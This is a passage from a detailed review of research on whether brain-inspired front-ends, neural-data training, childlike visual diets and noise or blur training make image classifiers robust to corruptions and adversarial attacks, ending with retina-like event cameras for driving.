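$$r = \mu + \sqrt{\mu}\;\xi$$

where μ is a unit's response, rescaled to the number of spikes that a V1 neuron typically fires in 25 milliseconds, and ξ is a fresh random number with a standard deviation of 1. The average μ is only about 0.32 spikes, which gives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.57. In a typical unit the noise is therefore larger than the signal. It stays on during both training and use.

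After these steps, the rest of the network is conventional and learns from ImageNet in the usual way. The researchers compared a VOneNet based on ResNet-50 with three other versions of the same network:

| Version of ResNet-50 | Unaltered pictures | Corruptions (ImageNet-C) | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6% | 38.8% | 16.4% |
| VOneNet | 71.7% | 40.0% | 51.1% |
| Adversarially trained at 4/255 | 62.4% | 32.3% | 52.3% |
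| Trained on adversarial noise and repainted pictures | 74.1% | 52.6% | 17.3% |

The paper reports an overall gain of 18 percentage points, averaged over corruptions and attacks, but almost all of it comes from the attacks. On corrupted images, VOneNet gained 1.2 points, while training on noisy and repainted pictures gained 13.8.

VOneNet resisted attacks nearly as well as an adversarially trained network and lost much less accuracy on unaltered pictures. But the attacks were weak, with a largest per-pixel limit of 1/255, a quarter of the limit used in the adversarial training. The adversarially trained network had lost accuracy on unaltered pictures in exchange for protection against stronger attacks, which the test did not include.

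### Which parts mattered

Dapello and colleagues then removed or altered one part of the V1 model at a time and retrained the network. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the complete VOneNet.

| Change to the V1 model | Attacks | Corruptions | Unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter settings drawn evenly from the biological range | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
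| No fine-striped filters | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No coarse-striped filters | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

Without noise, VOneNet's accuracy under attack was about 20%, only four percentage points above the standard network. Adding the same noise after the first block of a standard ResNet-50 gave less than half of VOneNet's total improvement, so the full improvement evidently depends on combining the filters with the noise.

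The exact monkey data seem to matter much less. Drawing the filter settings evenly from the biological range, instead of in the proportions found in monkeys, made no clear difference under attack. The noise also had little effect on how well the model predicted V1 responses, even though it supplied most of the robustness. Two networks with equally V1-like responses can therefore differ greatly in robustness, which complicates the original correlation. Dapello and colleagues acknowledge they can't yet explain when and why matching biology helps.

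The table also suggests that robustness is not a single property with a single source, because removing either the fine-striped filters or the noise made the network more robust to corruptions but less robust to attacks.

The researchers checked for gradient masking, because noise can stop an attack from finding a useful direction. They averaged ten gradients at every step and wrote the noise in a form that gradients could pass through. Accuracy fell to zero as the allowed perturbation grew, and attacks with more steps did more damage, as expected when the gradient is informative. When they switched the noise off during the attack, more than half of the gain in robustness remained. The noise had apparently made attacks harder and also trained the later layers to tolerate small disturbances.

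### Tests at the usual budget

These checks were good, but they didn't cover larger budgets. In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, Su and Kempe (2023) put the same V1 model in front of a small network and attacked it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, eight times the largest per-pixel budget in the original tests. They also averaged ten gradients at each step.

They compared it with a wavelet transform, a fixed set of filters that comes from mathematics and uses no monkey data, followed by noise of constant strength:

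| Network | Unaltered pictures | Attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| V1 model with its noise | 58.7% | 9.5% |
| V1 model without noise | 64.4% | 0.9% |
| Random fixed filters with the same noise | 68.3% | 0.1% |
| Wavelets with weak noise | 56.3% | 20.7% |
| Wavelets with stronger noise | 46.1% | 24.8% |
| Adversarially trained network | 58.1% | 31.5% |

The V1 model's 9.5% is about what guessing would give on ten categories, though an undefended network's accuracy typically falls to zero. Adversarial training gave a score more than three times as high, with nearly the same accuracy on unaltered pictures. These results confirm that the filters and the noise depend on each other. They also suggest that a monkey's particular filters aren't required, since wavelets did better.

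Su and Kempe also ran AutoAttack, under which the V1 model scored 27.6%, slightly more than the 26.2% for adversarial training. The V1 figure overstates the model's robustness, because a simpler attack had already reduced its accuracy to 9.5%. The noise probably made AutoAttack less effective. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) reports a similar problem with networks that alter each picture at random, where AutoAttack did much worse than attacks that averaged over the randomness. The wavelet networks also rely on noise, so a better attack might lower their scores too.

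Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) had to leave all seven VOneNets out of their survey of many networks, *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, because AutoAttack would not run on them. They attribute the failure to altered or masked gradients and suggest that the original study overestimated VOneNet's robustness. The failure is a reason to doubt that robustness, but it doesn't show that the attack can fool VOneNets. The score of 9.5% is stronger evidence, although it comes from tiny pictures and a network with only a few layers. An attack at 4/255 on full-sized photographs is needed to settle how VOneNet compares with today's adversarially trained ImageNet networks.

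### Adding the retina

V1 receives signals that the retina has already processed, and VOneNet largely skips that stage. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) added this stage in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*. Their model first compares each point with the average brightness around it, so a scene in shadow produces much the same signals as the same scene in sunlight. It then applies filters that respond to spots that differ from their surroundings. One of its pathways also evens out differences in contrast.

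They tested this with two standard networks on corrupted versions of small ImageNet pictures. The gains below are relative, so a 10% gain would mean accuracy rising from, say, 30% to 33%.

| Added stages | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| V1 model | 10.3% | 2.8% |
| Retina model | 12.7% | 13.7% |
| Both | 18.1% | 20.7% |

The retina model helped more than the V1 model, and combining them helped most. Both networks lost about 4% of their accuracy on unaltered pictures. The benefit also depended on which network followed the new stages. With both stages added, blur was ResNet18's worst type of corruption and VGG16's best. The experiment is reasonable evidence that early visual processing helps with corruption, but it didn't test attacks.

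A different part of the retina appears to help enormously against attacks, until the attacker takes it into account. Neighbouring light receptors are connected by gap junctions, channels that let electric current flow directly between cells. In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulate a grid with one receptor per pixel. The voltage V of receptor i follows

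$$c\,\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -g_L(V_i - E_L) + \sum_j g_{\text{gap}}(V_j - V_i) + I_i$$

where I is the current produced by light, c is the cell's capacity to store charge, and the first term on the right pulls the voltage back to its resting value E<sub>L</sub>. The sum runs over the neighbouring receptors and pulls each voltage towards theirs, which smooths the picture. The simulation lasts 300 milliseconds, and an ordinary network then classifies an image made from each receptor's peak voltage.

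On grey CIFAR-10 pictures with an attack budget of 0.03, slightly under 8/255, three networks with this filter scored between 44% and 68%. Two of them reached 83% and 85% after training on pictures with randomly blackened and whitened pixels. Those two scores are far too high to take at face value, since the record for colour CIFAR-10 is about 75%. They also show a standard warning sign of gradient masking, because the same two networks scored lower, at 76% and 79%, against a weaker attack with a single step and half the budget.

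The attacker in these tests computed the perturbation without allowing for the filter. When Yue and colleagues rewrote the filter as a network of 600 time steps so that gradients could pass through it, the robustness to attack disappeared. They accept that the gap junctions probably masked the gradient, but argue that this may still protect real eyes, because the cortex sends no signals back to the retina. The lack of such signals would not stop an attacker who had a good model of the retina. Gap junctions may well help animals to see through ordinary noise, but this experiment gives no good evidence that they protect against attacks.

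### Training on recordings from mice and monkeys

Researchers can train a network to resemble recorded brain activity without choosing a mechanism for it to copy. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) did this in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*. They showed natural pictures to mice, recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex, and used a predictive model to remove the random variation from the recordings. They then identified which pairs of pictures produced similar activity. While training a network to classify pictures, they penalised it whenever its responses to a pair were more or less similar than the mice's responses were.

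The trained networks were more robust to noise and attacks than the control networks. Dapello and colleagues call the result promising but point out that the tests used small greyscale images and that the method can't identify which features of the mouse cortex helped. Mice see much less fine detail than monkeys or people. The recordings may mainly have taught the networks to rely on coarse patterns, which are harder to change with a small perturbation, in which case the benefit would come from a limitation of mouse vision.

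In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations* (2022), Dapello, Kar and colleagues recorded from six macaques' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, at the far end of the visual pathway. They adjusted networks so that a late layer responded more like IT, while keeping their accuracy on object recognition. They then checked the resemblance on monkeys whose recordings they had not used for training. Networks with more IT-like responses were more robust to adversarial attack and made choices more like people's.

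The improvements carried over to pictures in a different style, but not to object categories missing from the recordings. This is a serious limit, because a mechanism that makes vision robust in general should also work for new objects. The networks may have learned useful facts about particular categories instead. More recordings could cover more categories, but experimenters can't show a monkey every kind of object that a classifier might be given.

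### Recurrence and peripheral vision

Most of these networks pass information in one direction, whereas the cortex also has recurrent connections, which carry signals within a stage or back to an earlier one. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) looked for the effect of these connections in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution of core object recognition behavior*. They first found hundreds of pictures that people and monkeys recognised but a one-way network did not. They then recorded from monkeys' IT cortex and measured how soon the activity contained enough information to identify the object.

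This took about 30 milliseconds longer for the difficult pictures than for control pictures that primates recognised equally well. One-way networks also predicted the late IT responses poorly. The simplest explanation is that the cortex uses the extra time for further processing. However, very deep one-way networks and recurrent networks both predicted the late responses better than shallower one-way networks did. A machine may therefore be able to replace repeated processing with more layers, which could help explain why larger networks have caught up on distorted pictures without copying the brain's loops.

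Kar and colleagues used difficult photographs, not adversarial perturbations, but there is some direct evidence on perturbations from a machine. In *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested RAFT, a network that estimates motion in video by repeatedly refining its estimate. They compared one, six and twelve rounds of refinement and found that recurrence made RAFT more robust to attacks designed with full access to the network. The result covers only one motion network, but it supports one of the explanations Elsayed and colleagues gave for why people with unlimited time resist perturbations that fool them at a glance.

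Peripheral vision is another possible source of robustness. Away from the centre of gaze, people seem to register the general texture of a region but lose the exact arrangement of its parts, which is why a letter surrounded by other letters is hard to read from the corner of the eye. Harrington and Deza (2022) compared this with adversarial training in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*. They generated images to match the internal responses of an adversarially trained network, an ordinary network, or a texture model of peripheral vision, and tested whether people could tell them apart.

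As the pictures moved further from the centre of gaze, people became almost unable to tell apart those made with the adversarially trained network. The same happened with pictures made with the texture model, but pictures made with the ordinary network remained easy to tell apart. Adversarial training thus appears to make a network discard some of the same information as peripheral vision. This result doesn't show that discarding that information makes people robust. A direct test would build the texture model into a classifier, train it without adversarial examples, and attack it with gradients that pass through the whole system.

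### A network wired like a fly's visual system

A network can copy biology more completely by using an animal's actual wiring. This is now possible for the fruit fly because researchers have mapped its connectome, the connections between its neurons. Garcia-Duran and colleagues tested FlyNet, a model of the fly's motion-detecting circuits with 45,669 neurons and 1.51 million connections taken from the map. Training can adjust only 734 of its parameters. The model had to tell whether an approaching object would hit or miss the observer, and an attacker could repaint the object's surface.

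FlyNet handled several common video corruptions but failed under attacks on surface texture. Two control networks kept the fly's cell types and general layout but not its detailed wiring. One had about five times as many connections as FlyNet and the other had the same number. Both were more robust than FlyNet on almost all the tests. The detailed wiring therefore seems to give the fly efficiency rather than robustness, since FlyNet needed up to 100,000 times less computation than the conventional networks.

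The way the attack worked is also revealing. A classic model of motion detection compares the brightness at one point a moment ago with the brightness at a neighbouring point now. For an approaching object, whose image expands, the comparison is

$$g(\tau) = \big\langle\, C_i(t-\tau)\,C_j(t) - C_j(t-\tau)\,C_i(t) \,\big\rangle$$

where C is the brightness relative to the average of the whole view, i is the point nearer the centre, j is its outer neighbour, τ is the delay, and the brackets mean an average over time and over all such pairs. When a bright patch moves outwards, it reaches i first and j later, so g is positive. If the patch turns from bright to dark on the way, the first product becomes negative and the model registers movement inwards.

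Flies, monkeys and people all experience this illusion, called reverse-phi. Flies that see it turn the wrong way. It also disrupted FlyNet, and the adversarial textures reversed the same quantity. The researchers could fool FlyNet with a texture that reversed g, without using the network to choose it. For each misleading texture, they also found a similar one, just as far from anything in training, that restored the correct answer. This ruled out the possibility that FlyNet failed only because the textures were unfamiliar.

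This attack on a model of a nervous system matches a known failure of the animal, which is rare. The researchers have not shown these textures to real flies, so the effect on the fly is still a prediction. The match suggests that evolution can leave a visual system with an exploitable weakness if that weakness seldom matters in natural scenes.

### Whether brain-like networks are more robust

The experiments above concern selected mechanisms. Hoak and colleagues made a broader comparison of 118 networks, using 106 tests from Brain-Score, a public collection. Some of the tests measure how well a network predicts the responses of neurons in monkeys, some compare its choices with people's, and others measure its performance on altered or unusual pictures. They then ran AutoAttack on each network with perturbation limits of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255.

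Average similarity to neural recordings explained at most 13% of the differences in robust accuracy. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1%, and only at the smallest attack budget. At larger budgets, networks that chose more like people on many of the individual behavioural tests tended to be easier to attack. Average performance on altered pictures explained up to 27%, but not at the largest budget.

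A few individual tests were much better predictors. Two measured how well a network predicted the activity of neurons in V1 and V2, the next cortical stage, while monkeys looked at natural textures. The others measured shape bias on cue-conflict pictures. The V1 test is similar to the one that led to VOneNet and may use the same recordings. The survey therefore partly supports the original correlation, but also shows that the correlation doesn't extend to brain similarity in general.

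Even these stronger relationships don't show what causes robustness. Adversarially trained networks predict V1 unusually well and have a strong shape bias, so a test score can predict robustness simply because it reflects whether a network had this training. It would help to repeat the analysis without these networks, as Dapello and colleagues did for V1.

*Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, by Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), gives a clue about why a brain-like first stage achieves so little by itself. When people watch a video, their internal representation seems to change along a straighter path from frame to frame than the pixels do. To measure this in a network, the researchers take its responses x to successive frames and compute the angle between one change and the next:

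$$v_t = x_t - x_{t-1}, \qquad c_t = \arccos\!\left(\frac{v_t \cdot v_{t+1}}{\|v_t\|\,\|v_{t+1}\|}\right)$$

An angle of zero means the path continues straight. Among networks trained to recognise objects, adversarial training consistently made the path straighter at the output. Networks designed for robustness to corruption did not show this effect. Adding V1-like filters straightened the path in the early layers, but the later layers, which learned in the ordinary way, did not reliably keep it straight.

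## Training networks on a child's visual experience

Image classifiers usually train on clear photographs from start to finish. A newborn sees a blurry, low-contrast and nearly colourless world, and its vision takes years to reach adult quality. Human robustness may therefore come from what people have seen, and perhaps the order in which they saw it, rather than from special circuits. Researchers have tested this idea by training ordinary networks on pictures that are blurry, noisy or similar to what a child sees. They mostly tested robustness to image corruptions, and the few adversarial attacks they ran were weak.

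### A simulated childhood

*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) collects measurements of how eyesight develops from birth to age 25 and turns them into a training schedule. Each pass through the training pictures corresponds to an age, and a program degrades every picture to match eyesight at that age.

The program first blurs the picture to match the child's acuity, using a blur of width

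$$\sigma = \frac{4 \cdot (20/600) \cdot w}{100\,x}$$

where w is the picture's width in pixels and x is the acuity as a fraction. A newborn's acuity is roughly 20/600, which means seeing at 20 feet what an adult with normal sight can see at 600. For a picture 224 pixels wide, σ is then about 9 pixels. At normal adult acuity (20/20) it is 0.3 pixels, which is hardly any blur.

The next step imitates poor sensitivity to contrast. The program breaks the picture down into striped patterns of different widths and deletes every pattern whose power is below

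$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\;1)}$$

Here P<sub>max</sub> is the power of the strongest pattern, t is the age in months, and C<sub>t</sub> is the contrast sensitivity measured at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the main version β is 0.0001, so at birth the program deletes patterns with less than about a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power. Finally, the program mixes the colour picture with a grey copy, and the share of colour grows with age.

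The human measurements determine only part of the schedule. Lu and colleagues had to choose β, λ and the number of months each pass represents. They tried 48 combinations on a small dataset and picked three with different balances between accuracy and shape bias. They used these settings unchanged on larger datasets and other networks.

On 1.5 million pictures in 565 everyday categories, a ResNet-50 trained in the standard way had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The version of the schedule that favoured accuracy raised these to 0.70 and 65.0%. A balanced version reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy, and the version that favoured shape reached 0.90, close to the 0.96 of adults. The balanced schedule also raised shape bias in eight other network designs, including vision transformers.

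A high score on cue-conflict pictures doesn't guarantee that a network uses shape elsewhere, so the researchers added a test with objects hidden in the layout of a scene, such as a bazaar arranged in the outline of a cat. The shape-favouring network identified the hidden object in 36.2% of pictures, compared with 8.7% for a standard ResNet-50. A network trained on repainted photographs reached only 14.3%, although such training produces a high shape bias.

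The best general-purpose model on this test, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 21.2%, but the comparison is weak. Lu and colleagues write that they explicitly asked such models to identify the shape, but the instruction they print asks only for one of 1,000 ImageNet labels. A model that names the scenery instead of the shape has still followed that instruction.

On heavily corrupted pictures, the balanced network was about twice as accurate as the standard one for noise, blur and weather effects, and three to four times as accurate for damage such as compression and missing pixels. As blur increased, the balanced network's accuracy fell roughly as people's did. Both networks learned from the same fairly small collection of pictures, so the result doesn't show how the schedule compares with web-scale training.

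The evidence on adversarial perturbations is much weaker. Under projected gradient descent, accuracy rose from 11% to 39%, but the highest limit on perturbation size was 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 pixel scale. The usual limit on ImageNet is about 16 times larger. The network also beat adversarially trained ones on random noise, which Lu and colleagues count as an attack although it is a corruption.

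### The order of experience

To test whether the childlike order mattered, and not just the degraded pictures, Lu and colleagues trained another network with the same levels of acuity, contrast and colour in random order. It made fewer choices based on shape than the chronological network, especially in the middle and later parts of training. Order therefore contributes to shape bias, but the researchers didn't compare the two networks on corrupted images or adversarial attacks.

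They also trained networks with only some of the three changes. Contrast alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for blur alone, 0.44 for blur and colour together, and about 0.85 for all three. Contrast also improved robustness the most, although each result comes from a single network. These results seem to count against blur as the most important change, but the effects of blur and contrast overlap. Fine detail in photographs is usually faint, so deleting faint patterns also removes much of the detail.

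An earlier experiment suggests that a blurry start may not be enough. Hojin Jang and Frank Tong trained networks on pictures that gradually went from blurry to clear, and the networks soon lost their ability to recognise blurry objects. Lu and colleagues' networks may have avoided this partly because their training included random blur and other standard variations throughout. A version trained without the random blur had a similar shape bias, but Lu and colleagues don't report how well it recognised blurred pictures.

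### Blur throughout training

People constantly see blur, because objects nearer or further than the point of focus are blurred and vision away from the centre of gaze is coarse. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, therefore tested the effect of mixing blurry and clear pictures throughout training. They trained eight networks in three ways: on clear pictures only, on a "weak" mixture and on a "strong" one. The weak mixture was based on measurements of defocus during everyday tasks, and 69% of its pictures were clear. The strong mixture represented the coarseness of peripheral vision, using five levels of blur equally often, from none to a σ of 8 pixels.

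Blur training significantly improved accuracy on 14 of 19 corruptions, including several kinds of noise absent from the networks' training. The strong mixture didn't help with fog, frost, snow or low contrast. It raised shape bias to over 60%, still well below the human level. On the 17 sets of altered pictures from the 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, blur-trained networks were more accurate and their errors were more consistent with people's.

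The networks also became better models of the brain. Jang and Tong used brain scans of ten people to find which pictures produced similar responses in each visual area, then checked whether the same pictures produced similar responses in a network. Strong-blur networks matched both early and late visual areas better than standard networks did. In monkeys, they better predicted the responses of individual neurons in V1 and V2 but not in IT cortex, so the evidence is strongest for the early visual areas.

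The weak mixture modelled defocus more realistically but helped less. The argument that blur contributes to human robustness therefore depends largely on peripheral vision, and assumes that coarse peripheral views help train the recognition of objects in central vision. An exploratory test with one network, trained on pictures that were clear in the middle and increasingly blurred towards the edges, supports that assumption.

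Blur training did little against attacks, raising accuracy only from 13.6% to 19.6% at a budget of 0.001. In this study, a recurrent network gained no more from blur training than a one-way network with the same number of processing steps, although recurrent connections have also been proposed as a source of robustness.

### Networks trained on noise

Noise allows a closer comparison with people, because experimenters can measure how much of it each observer tolerates. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, combined a picture S with noise N in proportion w:

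$$T = wS + (1-w)N$$

A lower w means a fainter picture. There were two kinds of noise. One varied independently at every pixel, like television static, and the other had cloudy patterns with the same balance of coarse and fine detail as a natural picture. This table gives the w at which observers named half of the objects correctly.

| Observers | Static | Cloudy noise |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people | 0.255 | 0.315 |
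| Eight standard networks | 0.535 | 0.446 |

The networks needed much more of the picture than people did, and did worse with static than with the other kind of noise, while people did better with static. The researchers then trained one of the networks, VGG-19, on clear pictures and on pictures with each kind of noise. After this training, it beat all 20 people on both kinds of noise and, like them, did better with static.

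Jang and colleagues also compared people and networks on individual pictures. People watched 800 objects emerge slowly from visual noise and pressed a key when they could name each one. The correlation between human and network thresholds was 0.24 for a standard VGG-19 and 0.53 for the noise-trained one. Two halves of the human group correlated at 0.94, so the noise-trained network still failed to account for most of the variation in difficulty between pictures. In brain scans of eight people, activity in visual areas matched the noise-trained network's responses better than the standard network's from the fourth layer onwards.

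Noise training also carried over to some new conditions. Training on static helped with salt-and-pepper noise, whereas Geirhos and colleagues had found in 2018 that training on one kind of pixel noise barely helped with another. A noise-trained network was better at recognising vehicles in 102 photographs of bad weather. But training on static alone didn't help with cloudy noise. In *Noise increases the correspondence between artificial and human vision*, a commentary on the study, Thompson (2021) points out that two kinds of noise are too few to settle how well such training generalises. She thinks people probably have further biases, missing from current networks and training methods, that help them with unfamiliar corruptions.

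### Practice in adults

If experience makes vision robust, adults should improve with practice. In *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, Jang and Tong (2025) gave 20 people 800 training trials with objects obscured by visual noise. Afterwards, the participants could recognise new pictures in heavier noise than before, so they hadn't just memorised the training pictures.

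A further experiment tested what they had learned. Thirty-two people practised for 400 trials, half of them with eight kinds of animal and half with eight kinds of inanimate object, such as teapots and jeeps. The animal group improved on new animal pictures but not on objects, and the object group showed the reverse, although its difference between trained and untrained categories was only marginally significant. People had therefore learned what particular things look like in static, rather than learning a general way to ignore it or merely getting used to the task.

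Unlike people, standard networks trained on one group of categories became much better at that group but also moderately better at the other. Jang and Tong then trained the networks on all 16 categories in mild noise until they were about as robust as people were before practice. After that, further training in heavy noise gave improvements specific to the trained group, as it had in people. When they allowed only the first four layers of a standard VGG-19 to change, most of the improvement was general, whereas when only the later layers could change, it was mostly specific to the trained categories.

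Jang and Tong infer that people start the experiment with a general tolerance of noise, acquired from seeing rain, snow and dust, and that practice adds knowledge of particular categories. The experiment supports the second claim better than the first. The networks gained their general tolerance through training, but a person born with noise-suppressing circuits would also start with that tolerance and could improve in the same way.

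### What young children can already do

Children provide a better test of whether robustness needs long experience. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested 146 children and adolescents aged 4 to 15 on pictures with salt-and-pepper noise, pictures with scrambled local structure, and cue-conflict pictures. The children saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and pointed to one of 16 icons. Even the 4- to 6-year-olds relied heavily on shape and coped better with the distortions than networks trained on ImageNet.

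The researchers also estimated how many images children have seen and concluded that children need relatively little data compared with robust networks, some of which train on as many as 3.6 billion pictures. They think children's robustness is unlikely to come merely from accumulated experience with distorted images.

The size of a child's visual dataset depends on what counts as an image. A five-year-old who has been awake for 12 hours a day has had nearly 80 million waking seconds. At one image per second, that is about 60 times the 1.3 million pictures in ImageNet, though far fewer than the largest training sets contain. Consecutive views are often almost identical, so the child's data are less varied than the total suggests. But networks also process the same pictures repeatedly. Lu and colleagues' training made 300 passes through 1.5 million pictures, or 450 million presentations. Children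 clearly learn from less data than web-scale models do, but their advantage over ImageNet networks may have as much to do with the kind of experience as with its amount.

The choice of pictures may also have favoured the children. Huber and colleagues wanted to avoid frustrating the children, so they used only pictures that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments. This probably removed some pictures that are hard for people but not for networks.

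Young children's vision is also not yet fully robust. Jang and colleagues cite evidence that children improve considerably at recognising objects in static between the ages of 3 and 5, and that adults do better still. In *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood*, 4- to 5-year-olds looked for parts of objects in two-tone images, which contain only black and white patches. When the real outline was broken or hidden, they often chose a similar outline elsewhere, such as a hat-like shape that wasn't the hat. In Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective*, toddlers recognised silhouettes about as well as realistic pictures but did worse with blurred ones, even though their own vision had been blurry in infancy.

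Children born with cataracts offer more direct evidence that early experience matters. Lu and colleagues cite cases in which such children had lasting trouble recognising how the parts of a face or object are arranged, even after surgery. They suggest that the children missed part of the normal slow development of sight. But the cataracts also deprived the children of normal vision for a time, which could cause lasting harm whatever the order of their later visual experience.

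### The band of detail that people use

One difference between people and networks, in how they use spatial frequency, has persisted through every kind of training tested so far. Spatial frequency is the number of light and dark stripes that fit across a picture. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and high frequencies carry fine detail. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured which frequencies 14 people and 76 networks use to recognise objects. They added noise to grey, low-contrast pictures in one narrow band of frequencies at a time, and found how much noise in each band reduced accuracy to 50%. If a little noise in a band is enough, the observer must depend on that band.

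People depended on a frequency band about one octave wide, meaning its highest frequency is twice its lowest. They use the same band to read letters. The networks' bands were two to four times as wide, so noise at frequencies people ignore could still mislead the networks. The 76 networks included vision transformers, networks trained on very large datasets, and VOneNet, which has fixed V1 filters.

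The narrow band may help make people robust, and the researchers suggest that networks with narrower bands might be more robust too. But a network can evidently become more robust without narrowing its band. Adversarial training, which makes networks more robust to attack, widened their bands further. Blur training also broadened the range of frequencies to which individual units responded in most of Jang and Tong's networks.

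In *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream* (2026), Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues looked for the band's origin in the brain. They scanned ten people viewing noisy scenes, then had a program identify each scene from the activity in one visual area at a time. The band of noise that disrupted identification was about two octaves wide from V1 through to the late visual areas, close to the researchers' current estimate of 1.5 octaves for human behaviour. Halving the program's accuracy took eight times as much noise in the late areas as in V1. They conclude that V1 sets the width of the band and that later areas progressively suppress the noise.

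Training can produce something like the later suppression, since static also had progressively less effect in later layers of the noise-trained VGG-19. The narrow band is more likely to be built in. Recognizing the pictures doesn't require a narrow band, since an ideal observer would use all the available frequencies, and none of the 76 networks acquired one. But these measurements all come from adults or networks, so experience in infancy could still have helped to narrow the human band.

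## Cameras that sense as a retina does

Training can only help a network use the information that its camera delivers. If glare has turned part of an image white, no amount of training will let the network detect a pedestrian there. In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. The cars were using Tesla's driver-assistance software, "Full Self-Driving", and had entered areas of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. All three degrade an image before it reaches the network. But the software may also have failed to recognise things that the cameras did capture, and opening an investigation doesn't establish a defect.

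Some engineers are trying to prevent this damage with sensors modelled on the retina. Their tests cover corruption and delay, and provide little evidence about adversarial perturbations.

### How a retina adapts and signals change

Engineers give the range of light that a sensor can handle in decibels:

$$\text{dynamic range} = 20\,\log_{10}\frac{I_{\max}}{I_{\min}}$$

where I<sub>max</sub> and I<sub>min</sub> are the brightest and dimmest light that it can measure. The human eye exceeds 160 decibels, according to Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Full vision adaptation in mixed-light conditions enabled by dynamic water adsorption/desorption*. That is a ratio of 100 million to one, although the eye can't cover the whole range at once.

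The eye copes with a wide range of light levels partly by using two kinds of receptor. Rods work in dim light, and cones provide colour and fine detail in brighter light. Both contain pigments that light breaks down and the cell then rebuilds. In bright light, rods lose their pigment faster than they can replace it and become less sensitive, while cones rebuild theirs fast enough to keep working. In the dark, the rods' pigment builds up again, but full adaptation can take 20 to 30 minutes (Tkacik, 2026, *Artificial eyes could bring human-like sight to self-driving cars, robots*). Nerve cells in the retina adjust much faster by comparing the light at each point with its recent level and with the light nearby.

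The retina therefore sends the brain mostly edges, movement and flicker. One pathway carries colour and fine detail but responds slowly, while another is colour-blind and coarse but responds quickly to change. A system that signals change would struggle to detect things that stay still, but the eye's constant small movements keep shifting the image across the receptors.

### A pixel that responds to change

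An event camera copies the retina's response to change. Each pixel works independently and sends a signal, called an event, when the logarithm of its brightness has moved far enough since its last event. Gehrig and Scaramuzza (2024), in *Low-latency automotive vision with event cameras*, write the condition as

$$p\,[\,L(t) - L(t-\Delta t)\,] > C$$

where L is the log brightness, Δt is the time since the pixel's last event, C is the threshold, and p is +1 for brightening and −1 for darkening. The event contains only the pixel's position, the time and the sign p.

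Suppose that C is 0.1, so a pixel responds to changes of about 10%. A person in a dark coat walks past and halves the light reaching the pixel:

| Scene | Brightness before and after | Change in brightness | Change in log brightness | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlit street | 10,000 to 5,000 | −5,000 | −0.69 | 6 |
| Street at dusk | 10 to 5 | −5 | −0.69 | 6 |
| Dusk, with a faint shadow instead | 10 to 9.5 | −0.5 | −0.05 | 0 |
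| Dusk, with nothing moving | 10 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sunlit and dim streets give the same result because taking the logarithm turns a ratio into a difference. If E is the strength of the light, and r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> are the shares of it that the background and the coat reflect, then

$$\log(E\,r_2) - \log(E\,r_1) = \log r_2 - \log r_1$$

and E cancels out. The pixels also don't share an exposure time. An ordinary camera has to choose one exposure for the whole picture, which may be too long for a headlight and too short for the pavement beside it. The event camera that Zhang and Nurmikko (2026) used in *Neuromorphic Optical Tracking and Imaging of Randomly Moving Targets*, a study of imaging through fog, had a dynamic range of up to 120 decibels, or a million to one.

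The delay is short because a pixel doesn't wait for the next frame. If the coat's edge takes 3 milliseconds to darken the pixel at a steady rate on the log scale, the first event comes after about 0.4 milliseconds. A camera running at 20 frames per second might not take its next picture for another 50 milliseconds. There is also less blur, because an ordinary frame adds up all the light that arrives while the shutter is open, which smears anything that moves.

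The last row of the table explains both the small amount of data and the main weakness. When a fixed camera views a still scene under steady light, its pixels produce nothing except occasional noise, so a parked car becomes invisible. To make event recordings of photographs, researchers have to move the camera in front of them, much as the eye moves. Most of the view changes when a camera is on a moving car, so it has less of this problem but also saves less data.

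### An event camera joined to an ordinary one

Gehrig and Scaramuzza dealt with the weakness by pairing an event camera with a colour camera that took 20 frames per second. Driver-assistance cameras usually take 30 to 45, which leaves gaps of 22 to 33 milliseconds between frames. They wanted to detect cars and pedestrians during the gaps without transmitting and processing many more frames.

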